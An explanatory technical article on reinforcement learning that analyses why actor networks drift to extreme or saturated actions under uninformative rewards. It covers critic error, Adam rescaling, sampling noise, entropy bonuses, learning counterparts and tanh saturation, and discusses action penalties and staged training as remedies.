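# Policies that run to extreme actions when the reward is uninformative, and action penalties as a remedy

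## What does it mean for an actor to drive its action to infinity?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that number. This relies on the reward depending on the agent's actions. Sometimes it doesn't, perhaps only early in training. In some systems, the agent's behaviour then drifts towards the largest or smallest available action in every situation, rather than staying roughly where it started. It can remain there even after the reward begins to depend on the action. A common remedy is to penalise the agent for large actions.

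### A car in a valley

*Mountain Car Continuous*, a practice task from the open-source library Gymnasium, illustrates the problem. A car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a goal on top of the right-hand hill. The state is what the agent observes at a given moment, here the car's position and velocity. The action is a single number between −1 and 1 that sets the force and direction of the motor. At full force, the motor changes the velocity by only 0.0015 per step, while the slope can take away as much as 0.0025, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. An attempt ends at the goal or after 999 steps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and the published task also subtracts a small penalty for using the motor. If we set that penalty aside for now, the reward is zero at every step until the car reaches the goal.

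A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, called the actor. Some actors output the action itself. Others output a probability distribution, typically a bell curve defined by its centre and width, and the agent draws its action from that. Many methods also train a second network, the critic, which estimates the total future reward after an action, with later rewards counting for less. The estimate includes distant rewards because a push to the left may lead to a reward only a hundred steps later, when the car clears the hill.

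### How the actor learns

Two update rules do most of the work. One of them, the policy gradient, suits a policy that draws its actions at random. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, give a version that for a single sampled state amounts to

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(q_w(s,a) - v(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here θ stands for the actor's adjustable weights, Δθ for the change to them, and α for a small positive step size. In state s, the policy draws action a with probability π_θ(a|s), or probability density if actions are continuous. The gradient ∇_θ ln π_θ(a|s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. The critic, whose own weights are w, estimates the action's value as q_w(s,a). The baseline v(s) is the estimated average value over all the actions the policy might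 have drawn in that state. Subtracting it from q_w(s,a) gives the advantage. The update makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive, meaning the action is better than average for that state, and less likely when its advantage is negative.

The other rule is for an actor that outputs one definite action, μ_θ(s). Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, built their algorithm DDPG on it. For one state it reads

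$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\nabla_a q_w(s,a)\Big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(s).$$

The factor ∇_a q_w(s,a) is the slope of the critic's estimate as the action changes, and the vertical bar means that the slope is evaluated at the actor's current action. The factor ∇_θ μ_θ(s) describes how that action changes with the actor's weights. If slightly more force to the right raises the critic's estimate, the update changes the weights so that the actor outputs slightly more force to the right. The update uses only the critic's slope at the current action, so a very high estimate for some distant action does not affect it.

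The two rules are closely related. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that when a policy outputs an action plus noise, the policy gradient turns into the deterministic rule as the noise shrinks to zero. Soft actor-critic (SAC), another widely used algorithm, is between them because it draws its actions at random but also follows the critic's slope.

Suppose that every action in a state leads to the same future reward. A perfect critic would then give every action the same value. Every advantage would be zero, as would the slope, so neither rule would move the actor. But critics in training make errors, and these errors and sampling noise can still move the policy, which is called drift.

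### Three forms of an extreme action

Driving an action to infinity means that some quantity inside the actor keeps growing with no sign of settling, although the actual output is always finite. Which quantity grows depends on how the actor expresses its choice.

If nothing limits the output, the action grows. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*, trained agents to play simulated football. At each step an agent had to pick one of four moves (dash, turn, tackle or kick) and fill in numbers such as a power between 0 and 100. When nothing enforced those ranges during learning, the numbers routinely left them after a few hundred updates, and with further training they headed for "astronomically large values". They had no natural stopping point because each update increases a value as long as the critic's slope is positive there. The reward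 in this experiment did depend on the agent's actions, though, and dashing faster often is a good idea in football, so the experiment is good evidence of what a runaway action looks like but weaker evidence that an uninformative reward causes it.

Most systems limit the action by passing the actor's raw number, the pre-activation u, through a squashing function, usually the hyperbolic tangent, so that the action a = tanh(u) always lies between −1 and 1. The pre-activation itself can still grow without limit. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that tanh(3), tanh(4) and tanh(5) are nearly identical, at about 0.995 and above. An observer watching the car would see the motor at full force the whole time while u climbed from 3 to 50. This is called saturation, which means that the pre-activation is so large that the squashed action barely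 responds to further change. A small change in u changes the action by 1 − a² times as much, and *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) gives that factor as 0.19 when the action is at 0.9 and 0.02 when it is at 0.99.

An actor that chooses from a fixed set of options gives each one a raw score, called a logit, instead of outputting a force. It converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. With two options, a gap of 5 between the logits gives the higher-scoring one a probability of about 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives it about 0.99995. Because a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite gap, the logit can keep growing as the probability approaches 1, much as the pre-activation can keep growing as a squashed force approaches its limit.

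An extreme action can be the right one. Emergency braking calls for the limit, and so do some problems of steering with thrusters. Saturation also does not always do visible harm. In *VRL3* (2022), a system that learns control from camera images, the pre-activations became fairly large on the simulated Adroit tasks with little effect on performance, possibly because the system added its exploratory noise after the squashing. Extreme actions become a problem when the actor gives the same one in every state, which is one form of a degenerate policy. Hausknecht and Stone found this when they added a squashing function. Their agents chose the same move with the same maximum or minimum numbers at every step, and none learned to approach the ball reliably. In the valley, the equivalent is a car that always pushes right at full force. By the task's equations, it climbs part of the hill, rolls back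 and repeats this until time runs out. This does not improve the agent's score, so the failure differs from specification gaming, where an agent scores well in a way its designer did not intend.

### Four ways a reward can be uninformative

Here, a reward is uninformative when it does not distinguish good actions from bad ones among those the policy currently tries. This can happen in quite different ways.

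The simplest uninformative reward is one that is the same for every action. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) constructed such a case in *The Problem with DDPG*. They began with a toy task on a line, where the agent moves by at most 0.1 per step and any step to the left of the start earns the reward. Then they removed the reward, leaving nothing to learn, and trained on random samples of states and actions. The actor still went quickly to one of its two limits, moving by 0.1 or by −0.1 in every state.

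Far more often, a reward exists somewhere but is constant wherever the policy currently samples. In the car task without the motor penalty, reaching the top of the hill earns 100 points, and every other attempt scores zero, however close it came. Football with points only for goals is similar, since random play almost never produces one. The agent's early data from such a task look just like data from a task with no reward at all. But a lucky attempt can still reach the reward, and an actor that has drifted to a limit by then may be badly placed to make use of the discovery.

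A reward can also be informative about most of an action but ignore one component. When the football agent decides to turn, its number for kicking power has no effect, so the true slope for that number is zero. The estimated slope may not be zero, because a critic that takes all the numbers as inputs can come to depend on all of them. *Multi-Pass Q-Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Parameterised Action Spaces* (2019) calls the result "false gradients" and shows, in a game where a character can run, hop or leap, that the estimated value of one move changes with numbers that belong only to another. It is less clear how much harm this does. The paper notes that averaging over many samples may cancel part of the effect, and Hausknecht and Stone concluded from their successful agents that the critic had learned to direct its gradients to the right numbers without being told which they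 were.

The remaining possibility arises only when there is a second learner. *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulated economy in which firms, consumers and a government all learn at once. A firm chooses a price from 0 to 2,500 in steps of 500. If its prices are so high that consumers stop buying, all such prices earn it equally little, and according to the paper, it can get stuck there, with extreme prices and no production. An export market that buys at any price above a minimum reduces this risk. In the version without exports, training mostly ended with very little work or consumption, and changes to wages, prices or taxes often "simply do not have any effect". In *The AI Economist* (2021), a tax planner and simulated workers depend on each other in a similar way, and the planner starts learning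 only after the workers have adapted to a wide range of taxes.

Communication between agents raises the same difficulty, but with a different result. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, had one agent look at a handwritten digit and send one of 20 messages to a second agent, which saw a digit of its own and had to name the sum. As long as the listener ignores the messages, the speaker gets the same reward for all 20. Yet training in this setting typically gets stuck with a speaker that sends random symbols, and an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions random, pushes it further in that direction. So when the reward is uninformative, other influences can move the policy, and whether it ends up at an extreme depends on what they are.

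### Reward shaping and the action penalty

Reward shaping means adding terms to the reward to guide learning. Hausknecht and Stone rewarded their football agents for getting closer to the ball, for first coming within kicking distance and for moving the ball towards the goal, and gave them 5 points for scoring. They called it disappointing that such engineering was necessary, but if they had rewarded only goals, the agents would have had almost nothing to learn from.

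An action penalty is a shaping term that subtracts more from the reward as the action grows. The motor penalty left out of the valley task above subtracts 0.1 × a² at every step, so a gentle push scores better than a hard one even when the car gets nowhere near the goal. Full force for all 999 steps subtracts 99.9 points, almost exactly what reaching the goal adds. Designers often choose far smaller penalties. In Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, where the agent swings a rod upright, the motor penalty never exceeds 0.004 per step, while the total penalty for a step can reach about 16.3.

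The linear-quadratic regulator, a classic design in control engineering, uses the same device. It minimises the sum of two terms, one for distance from the target and one for the size of the control action. There the penalty expresses a preference for modest effort, whereas here it is meant to stop runaway actions, and it need not be part of the reward. *VRL3* leaves the reward unchanged and adds a penalty on the pre-activation to the actor's training objective, which applies only when the pre-activation exceeds 5 in absolute value. This is not strictly reward shaping, but it is an action penalty in the broad sense, because the objective falls as the actor's output grows.

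## Why does a policy move when the reward ignores its action?

If the agent receives the same reward c whatever it does, no change to the actor's weights can raise or lower the expected reward. For a policy that draws its actions at random, the calculation takes one line:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,c \;=\; c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) \;=\; c\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0.$$

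When the reward ignores the action, the true gradient is zero because the action probabilities add up to 1 for any policy weights. But practical algorithms estimate the gradient using a critic or a limited number of sampled actions, often with an extra term in the objective, and any of these can move the policy. When several agents learn together, the policy may also move because its action does affect the reward, but only until the other agents learn to respond.

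### A critic with a slight tilt

A critic starts out as a neural network with random weights, so its estimates vary slightly between actions even before training. Suppose the actor outputs a single number, a force, and the critic's estimate rises by 0.01 for each extra unit of force. The deterministic rule moves the action by the step size times this slope. With a step size of 0.001, that is 0.00001 per update, or 0.1 after 10,000 updates. The action drifts slowly at this rate, but every step goes in the same direction, so the distance grows in proportion to the number of updates.

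Adam, the optimiser that most deep learning systems use, makes the movement much faster. It does not apply the gradient directly. For each weight it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it changes the weight by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays at some value g, then m equals g and √v equals the absolute value of g, so the ratio is almost exactly 1 or −1. The weight moves by α per update whether the slope is 0.01 or 0.00001. In the example, the action now travels 10 units in 10,000 updates instead of 0.1. This rescaling is useful in ordinary training, where gradients in different parts of a network can differ in size by orders of magnitude. Here it discards the one fact that matters, which is that the slope is negligible.

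A real actor can move even faster, because Adam changes all of its weights at once. Suppose the last layer adds up 256 inputs with an average size of 0.5. If every weight shifts by 0.001 in the direction that raises the output, the pre-activation rises by 0.128 in one update. At that rate, it passes 3, which is deep in saturation, after 24 updates.

The actor can slow down if the slope keeps changing sign, because the gradients cancel in m but their squares do not cancel in v, so the steps shrink. It can also slow down because the critic may become flat as it learns that all actions are equally good. Whether this slows the actor in time depends on how fast the slope fades. With the usual settings, m reflects roughly the last ten updates and v roughly the last thousand. If the slope vanishes within a few dozen updates, m becomes small while v is still large, and the actor soon stops. But if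 the slope takes 10,000 updates to fall to about a third of its size, the actor still moves at about nine-tenths of full speed.

Matheron and colleagues isolated the critic's role in the policy's movement with a rewardless experiment called DRIFT. The actor started with actions close to zero and the critic with values close to zero. Across 10 random seeds, the critic's estimates fluctuated briefly and then settled, while the actor ran to one of its limits. Because the training data came from random sampling, poor exploration could not explain this result and the actor's behaviour could not bias the data.

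The critic's estimates can grow even when there is no reward. The target for each estimate is then a discounted copy of another estimate, so it can never exceed the largest existing one. But Matheron and colleagues explain that adjusting the network for one state and action also changes its output for others, which can raise the maximum.

DRIFT is good evidence that critic error alone can drive an actor to its limit, since nothing else in the experiment favoured one action over another. In the version of the task that does contain a reward, the actor drifted to the right in half of the runs, which is about what a randomly tilted critic would produce. The experiment did not compare optimisers, so it does not show how much of the speed came from rescaled gradients. It also used only one number for the state and one for the action. In a larger task, the critic might tilt in opposite directions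 in different states.

A constant nonzero reward may make the tilt worse. If every step gives a reward of 1 and the agent counts each later step's reward at 99% of the one before, the correct value of every action is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A critic that starts near zero must raise its estimates to that level. Once they are close to 100, a 1% difference between neighbouring actions would be about 1, far more than the initial tilt.

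### Noise from the agent's own sampling

The policy gradient can move a policy without any critic. Take a policy that draws its action from a bell curve with centre μ and width σ. An action drawn from it is a = μ + σε, where ε is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The direction that makes this action more likely is (a − μ)/σ², so with a constant reward c and no baseline the update to the centre is

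$$\Delta\mu = \alpha\,c\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\alpha c}{\sigma}\,\varepsilon.$$

A positive reward makes whatever the agent just did more likely. If the draw fell to the right of the centre, the centre moves right, and the next draw comes from the new position. The expected move is zero, but the moves accumulate, so the centre performs a random walk. Its typical distance from the start after n updates is αc√n/σ. With α = 0.01, c = 1 and σ = 0.1, a typical step is 0.1, and after 10,000 updates the centre is about 10 units away, in a task where the allowed actions may range only from −1 to 1.

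The random walk's typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps, whereas a tilted critic moves the actor in the same direction at every step. The table compares the random walk with an actor that follows a constant slope of 0.1, with the same step size and without Adam.

| Updates | Random walk, typical distance | Steady slope, distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
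| 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

Sampling noise is the larger effect early on, and a persistent slope overtakes it later.

A random walk with no bias toward extreme values still ends at extreme actions because the squashing function maps most of the number line to the two ends of the action range. If μ is the pre-activation, every value above 3 or below −3 gives an action within 0.005 of a limit. Once the typical distance of μ from zero is 10, about three-quarters of runs will be in that region.

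The width of the bell curve, σ, also changes. If the network sets ln σ, as is common, the same updates make ln σ follow a random walk with a typical step size of √2·αc. In the example, ln σ typically changes by about 1.4 over 10,000 updates, so the width grows or shrinks by a factor of about four. When the width shrinks, the centre moves faster, because its step size is αc/σ.

A baseline equal to c stops this movement, because the advantage is then c − c = 0 and every update is zero. An agent that does not know c can estimate it with a running average of past rewards. If the average starts at zero and each new reward moves it 1% of the way to c, the updates shrink towards zero as the estimate improves. With σ still at 0.1, the centre typically ends up 0.7 units from its start, however long training continues.

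But a baseline removes only the constant part of the reward. If the reward is c plus random noise unrelated to the action, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then even with the best baseline the policy's centre takes random steps of 0.05 and is typically 5 units from its starting point after 10,000 updates. Purely random rewards, which researchers have also tried on language models, are an example. Averaging over a batch of 100 samples makes each step ten times smaller. Some implementations then partly cancel that benefit by standardising the advantages (dividing them by their own standard deviation). *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which describes the simulated economy of firms and consumers, reports that this makes training more stable. But when the advantages differ only by noise of size 0.001, standardising enlarges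 that noise to size 1, much as Adam enlarges a negligible slope.

### Two actions and a walk that lingers

With a choice between two options, the policy depends on a single number, the gap θ between their logits, and the first option has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Under a constant reward c with no baseline, drawing the first option raises θ by αc(1 − p), and drawing the second lowers it by αcp. The first happens with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so the average change is again zero. The typical size of a change is

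$$\alpha c\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

This is half of αc when the options are equally likely and only a hundredth of αc when p is 0.9999. The walk therefore slows down as p approaches 0 or 1, and takes a long time to move away. For small steps, it spends about 2,500 times as long in a stretch of θ around p = 0.9999 as in an equally wide stretch around p = 0.5. Late in training, the policy is therefore likely to choose one option almost every time, although nothing favoured that option.

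The policy will not stay stuck there for good. If it draws the first option every time, the gap grows more and more slowly, and after n draws the probability of the second option is roughly 1/(αcn). The sum of 1/n over all n is infinite, so the second option will come up eventually. When it does, it pushes θ back by almost αc, a large step compared with the tiny ones that brought it there. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) formalises this with the "committal rate", which measures how fast an algorithm approaches certainty if it keeps drawing one action. The ordinary policy gradient with logits has a rate of 1 for every action, which matches the 1/n above. The paper proves that an algorithm can reach the best policy with certainty only if its rate for inferior actions is low.

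A popular variant, the natural policy gradient, does not slow down in the same way. Here it divides each update by the probability of the action drawn, so each repeat of the same option widens the gap by at least αc. The probability of the other option then falls exponentially, and there is a real chance that the agent never draws it again. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond variance reduction* that this can happen with two options that pay 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline below zero. Both options then have a positive advantage, so each draw makes a repeat more likely. In their simulations with a baseline of −1, using 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, the policy settled on the option that paid nothing in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest. Since a policy can lock onto the wrong option even when the other one pays more, it can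 also lock onto an arbitrary one when both pay the same.

### The dispute over unbounded logits

In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn make a related argument about rewards that do differ between actions. They discuss mode collapse, in which a policy narrows to a single output, and argue that policy-gradient methods can raise a logit without limit because of one modest reward.

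In one example, a language model completes the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding", which has a reward of 1, or "party", which has a reward of 0.5. The two words start out equally likely. The baseline starts at zero and then always equals the most recent reward. Each update adds the advantage, which is the reward minus the baseline, to the logit of the chosen word. The model first samples "wedding", which has an advantage of 1, so its probability rises to 73%. It then samples "party", which has an advantage of -0.5, so the logit for "party" falls and the probability of "wedding" rises to 82%. The baseline is now 0.5, so the next "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5 and its probability rises to 88%. Every later switch between the words widens the gap between their logits, and the probability of "wedding" approaches 1.

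Turner regards this as a flaw, even though "wedding" earns more reward, because a single situation should update the policy by only a finite amount. The process also penalises any option that earns less than the current average, which discourages exploration.

The argument matters for rewards that are almost constant, but it does not explain movement under a perfectly constant reward. In another of Turner and Einhorn's examples, pizza earns 10 and cookies earn 11, and there too the policy ends up choosing cookies with near certainty. If both words earned 1, the first draw would add 1 to one logit, the baseline would then match the reward, and the policy would stop moving.

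One reader of the post objected that the example works only because the baseline jumps to the latest reward. A correctly estimated advantage does not oscillate, the commenter argued, and oscillation is not what causes mode collapse. Turner replied that a modified version of the update converges even with the same jumpy estimates. Let Δ be the difference between the two rewards and p the probability of the better option. The gap between the logits grows on average by 2p(1 − p)Δ per draw, whether the baseline is the most recent reward or the exact average reward. So the commenter is right that oscillation is not the cause, and Turner is right that the logits have no upper limit. The growth is slow, however. With Δ = 0.5, the gap is about 9 after 10,000 draws and about 14 after a million.

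Another commenter thought the real problem was too little exploration, since an algorithm that favours whatever has worked so far may settle on one action before it has tried enough alternatives. Others questioned whether near-certainty is bad, since if one action saves a life and the other is murder, we want the policy to choose the first every time. Turner replied that an AI can learn to reason correctly without training that reinforces a line of reasoning infinitely.

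The modified update replaces the baseline with an estimate for the action drawn, so the updates shrink to zero once the agent can predict the reward. In the first example, the policy settles at a 63% probability of "wedding". Einhorn tested the modified update on a small three-layer network playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, immediately learned the best strategy, which was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. The modified version kept a mixture of both moves, but its results varied between trials, and Turner and Einhorn suspected that it was slowly converging towards choosing at random. If so, it would avoid mode collapse by losing most of the information in the reward. Later evidence led Turner to think that training on human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than the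 post had assumed, though Turner stood by the analysis under its assumptions.

### A bonus for randomness

Designers often add an entropy bonus so that a policy keeps exploring. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and for a bell curve it is

$$H = \ln\sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e).$$

The centre μ does not appear in this formula, so the bonus never moves it directly. As He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, point out, the gradient with respect to ln σ is exactly 1, however wide the curve already is. If the network sets ln σ and the bonus has weight β, each update adds αβ to ln σ. With nothing to oppose it, the width after n updates is

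$$\sigma_n = \sigma_0\,e^{\alpha\beta n}.$$

With α and β both at 0.01, the width grows 2.7-fold in 10,000 updates and about 22,000-fold in 100,000. With Adam, the weight of the bonus hardly affects how fast the width grows, because Adam rescales a constant gradient so that each update is about as large as the step size. At a step size of 0.001, the width grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 updates.

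The width σ grows exponentially because the network sets its logarithm. If the network set σ directly, the gradient would be β/σ, which shrinks as the curve widens. Starting from 0.1, with the same α and β and without Adam, the width would reach about 1.4 after 10,000 updates and would then grow only as the square root of the number of updates.

In ordinary training, the reward limits the effect of the bonus, because too much noise usually lowers the score. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the outcome as a balance that depends on the weight of the bonus, the scale of the reward and the initial policy. An uninformative reward does not counteract the bonus.

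This runaway differs from the other kinds because the policy switches between extreme actions instead of repeating one. Suppose the width has reached 10 and the system clips each action to the range from −1 to 1. About 92% of draws then land on a limit, split evenly between the two if the centre is near zero. In the valley task from earlier, the motor would switch at random between full force left and full force right, almost regardless of the state. The bonus also reduces the effect of sampling noise, because a wider curve slows the centre's random walk. With the numbers used above and no baseline, the centre's typical distance levels off at about 7, while the width keeps growing.

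He and colleagues measured the effect of the bonus in two tasks. In the first, they trained a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk, using tanh squashing, a bonus weight of 0.001 and three random seeds. After 145 million steps, the typical width was about 2.4 with the bonus and about 0.5 without it. Around 71% of muscle commands were within 5% of a limit with the bonus, compared with 30% without. In the second task, a simulated dog learned to stand, and the final width was about 0.85 with the bonus and 0.27 without. Even with the bonus, the dog policy's width was still falling late in training, so the reward was evidently strong enough to outweigh the bonus.

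Both tasks had informative rewards, so the experiments show the direction of the effect but not the unopposed exponential growth, for which the only support is the formula. On the walking task, 61% of the bell curves' centres were close to a limit with the bonus and 26% without it. The formula does not predict this difference, because the bonus exerts no direct force on the centre. The difference may arise because, when the noise is very wide, only a centre far from zero can reliably determine which way a muscle command goes.

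Runaway growth depends on measuring entropy before the squashing function. On a bounded range, entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so a bonus measured after squashing reduces the width once it grows too large. Entropy also has a maximum when the policy chooses among fixed options, and there the bonus pulls the logits together. Even so, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a language model trained with too strong a bonus spread its probability everywhere and produced incoherent text.

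### A counterpart that has not learned yet

Suppose a seller is learning what price to charge while the buyers are also learning. At first the buyers choose at random and buy half the time, whatever the price. The seller's expected revenue per customer at price p is therefore 0.5p, which has a slope of 0.5 at every price. With a step size of 0.1, each update raises the price by 0.05, so the price goes from 1 to 10 in 180 updates. If the seller's network outputs the logarithm of the price, the slope with respect to that output is 0.5p, which grows as the price rises, and the same increase takes about 20 updates.

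A higher price really does earn more from these buyers, so the seller raises it even without the noise or estimation error that caused the drift described so far. The reward reflects the buyers' ignorance and contains no information about which prices will work once they know what the product is worth to them. A better critic or a perfect baseline would not help, because the seller would still learn to raise the price. How far it raises the price depends on how quickly the buyers learn. If they start to respond to the price after 60 updates, the seller has reached 4, and if they need 600, it has reached 31.

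The closest documented case is the simulated economy in *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where firms risk getting stuck at very high prices. To avoid this, the paper trains the consumers first, with prices and wages that start fixed and then vary over a gradually wider range. The consumers therefore experience the full range before any firm starts to exploit them. The firms begin training next, and the government follows by the same procedure. The paper reports that training collapsed to trivial outcomes "much more often" without this staging, but gives no figures. It also cites a much smaller simulation by Sinitskaya and Tesfatsion (2015), in which learning could likewise end with no production or consumption.

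Even with the staging, firms raised prices rapidly and lowered wages as soon as they began to learn. The paper attributes this to the firms' economic power, because the consumers had already been learning for some time. A rising price alone therefore does not show that a seller is exploiting untrained buyers.

Taxes raise a similar problem. The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* trains a tax planner to maximize the product of equality and productivity, and shares all tax revenue equally among the workers. Workers who have not yet learned to respond to taxes produce as much at a rate of 100% as at zero. Higher taxes then increase equality without reducing production, so the planner's reward is highest at the maximum rate. With trained workers, however, complete redistribution produced near-perfect equality but very low productivity.

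The paper's stated concern is that workers find it hard to learn useful behaviour when an untrained planner sets random and sometimes very high taxes. It does not report a planner that ran to the maximum in this way, but its training schedule would guard against both problems. Workers first learn in an economy without taxes, and when the planner joins, a cap on tax rates rises gradually from 10% to 100%. The 2021 version of *The AI Economist* also phases in the penalty for labour, because many actions take effort and few bring income, so an inexperienced worker may otherwise settle on doing nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the instability to each side's problem changing as the other learns.

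Smaller games provide more direct measurements. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who learns to respond to it. In one game, both players want to coordinate, but the leader gets 2 from one way of coordinating and 1 from the other. When leaders were rewarded only for play after the follower had finished learning, all 25 trained leaders obtained 2. When they were also rewarded for play during the follower's learning, only 5 of the 25 did. With an added penalty of 5 for the leader whenever the two failed to coordinate, none of the leaders obtained 2.

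*Oracles & Followers* (2022) explains how this can happen. One leader strategy may bring a medium reward because followers learn the response quickly, while another would bring a higher reward but takes followers longer to learn. A leader that is rewarded during the learning period may never reliably find the second strategy. Both papers accept that rewarding the leader during this period can be sensible if the leader cares about the transition, as a designer of rules for human participants might. The leader in these games settled for a safe, mediocre outcome, whereas the seller runs to an extreme because random buyers make every price increase profitable until they learn.

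## Why does the policy stay at the extreme once the reward becomes informative?

Suppose the actor has drifted to full force in every state, and the reward then starts to depend on its action. The next updates often bring the actor back. They fail when the squashing function shrinks them to almost nothing, when the critic is flat around the current action, or when the policy no longer tries any action that would earn a different reward. The first and third obstacles can also trap a policy that learns directly from sampled rewards instead of from a critic.

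### A squashing function that hardly responds

When an actor follows the critic's slope through a tanh, each update changes the pre-activation u by

$$\Delta u = \alpha\,\frac{\partial q}{\partial a}\,\big(1-\tanh^2 u\big).$$

The last factor, the derivative of tanh, shrinks about sevenfold for each further unit of u once u is large. The table shows how long an actor then takes to return to zero, even with a perfectly clear signal. It assumes a critic slope of −1 everywhere, a step size of 0.01 and updates that act on u directly.

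| Pre-activation | Action | Derivative of tanh | Updates to return to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 141 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.0099 | 5,200 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.00018 | 276,000 |
| 10 | almost exactly 1 | 0.000000008 | 6 billion |

Without the squashing function, the action would go from 1 to 0 in 100 updates. Rounding makes this worse, because in single-precision arithmetic, a common format for training control policies, tanh(u) rounds to exactly 1 when u reaches about 9, and the computed derivative is then exactly zero.

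Adam can undo much of this because it rescales small gradients. If every state is saturated at 5, the actor can leave saturation at nearly full speed once the earlier, larger gradients have faded from Adam's running average, which may take thousands of updates. Adam helps less when only some states are saturated, because all states share the same weights and an unsaturated state can contribute a gradient thousands of times larger. Beyond about 9, the computed gradient is zero, so Adam cannot help.

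*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) reports pre-activations between 5 and 10 in the two actors of a flight controller and calls the saturation irreversible. This is nearly true at 10, but at 5 an actor can still move away from the extreme with enough updates or a suitable optimiser.

Saturation is also common in policies that work well. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) examined a trained SAC policy, mostly late in training when its performance was stable, and found that 46.4% of its samples fell where the derivative of tanh was below 0.05, which corresponds to actions beyond about ±0.975.

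*Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* tests this more directly. A cart had to come to rest at a target as fast as possible, which calls for full thrust one way and then the other. The score was minus the number of steps. Over ten runs, ordinary SAC averaged −31.6, close to the best score of about −30.3. Adding a term that restored the gradient lost in the tanh made the policy worse. Its actions were near a limit 99% of the time, its score averaged −195.5, and the cart reached the target in only 2% of attempts. A version that applied the term only when the action was between 0.9 and 0.999 in size averaged −108.6.

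According to the paper, the tanh factor slows the actor but does not change where it eventually settles, whereas the added term keeps pushing it outwards. The hard part of the task is switching direction, which the added term hinders. So a small derivative alone does not trap an actor that has a good signal from the start. The experiment did not test whether an actor can return after drifting far into saturation.

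Even without a critic, the small derivative affects a policy-gradient method if the network squashes the mean of the Gaussian before adding noise. If it adds the noise before squashing, the policy gradient does not include this derivative, but the noise has almost no effect on the action. At a pre-activation of 5, typical noise of 0.5 in either direction only moves the action between 0.99975 and 0.99997. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* limits the pre-activation for this reason.

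### A critic with no slope

In another trap, the critic's slope is zero, so the derivative of tanh no longer matters. Matheron and colleagues found it in 1D-TOY, the task that became DRIFT when they removed its reward. The agent starts at position 0, and any step that takes it below 0 gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, so even the smallest first move to the left earns the reward. Otherwise the attempt ends after 50 steps.

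With its standard exploration noise, DDPG learned this trivial task in only 94% of runs. That noise is weak at the start of each attempt, so Matheron and colleagues replaced it with a rule that picks a completely random action 10% of the time. Every attempt then had at least a 5% chance of succeeding on its first step. About 1% of runs still failed after 100,000 steps, and in every failed run the actor moved right by 0.1 in every state. These runs had found the reward. After a failed attempt, the networks trained on 5,000 samples, including an average of about six rewarded steps.

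The agent succeeded more often when it found the first reward earlier. In 63% of runs, it found the reward within 50 steps, and all of these runs succeeded. The success rate was 96% for the remaining runs, and fell to 87% among those that had found no reward in the first 1,600 steps. The actor drifts to a limit over a similar period, so a late reward often arrives after the actor has moved.

The deadlock then works as follows. The actor outputs 0.1 everywhere. The critic gives a value of 1 to any step that ends below 0, and a value of 0 to every other step. A step from 0.15 to 0.05 looks as if it should be worth something, since the reward is then one move away. But the critic's training target is

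$$y = r + \gamma\,q\big(s', \mu_\theta(s')\big),$$

where γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. It values a step on the assumption that the actor chooses what comes next, and this actor goes right. The target is therefore 0, which matches the critic's estimate, so the critic does not change. The actor's update uses the critic's slope at 0.1. The estimate there is 0 on both sides, so the slope is zero and the actor does not change either. Matheron and colleagues prove that this pair of actor and critic is a fixed point of both updates.

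In this deadlock, the critic's estimates are already correct for the current policy, so neither more accurate training nor better data would help. When Matheron and colleagues let the optimal policy collect all new samples after 20,000 steps, the stuck runs stayed stuck. The actor's update uses only the state from each sample, not the action or reward.

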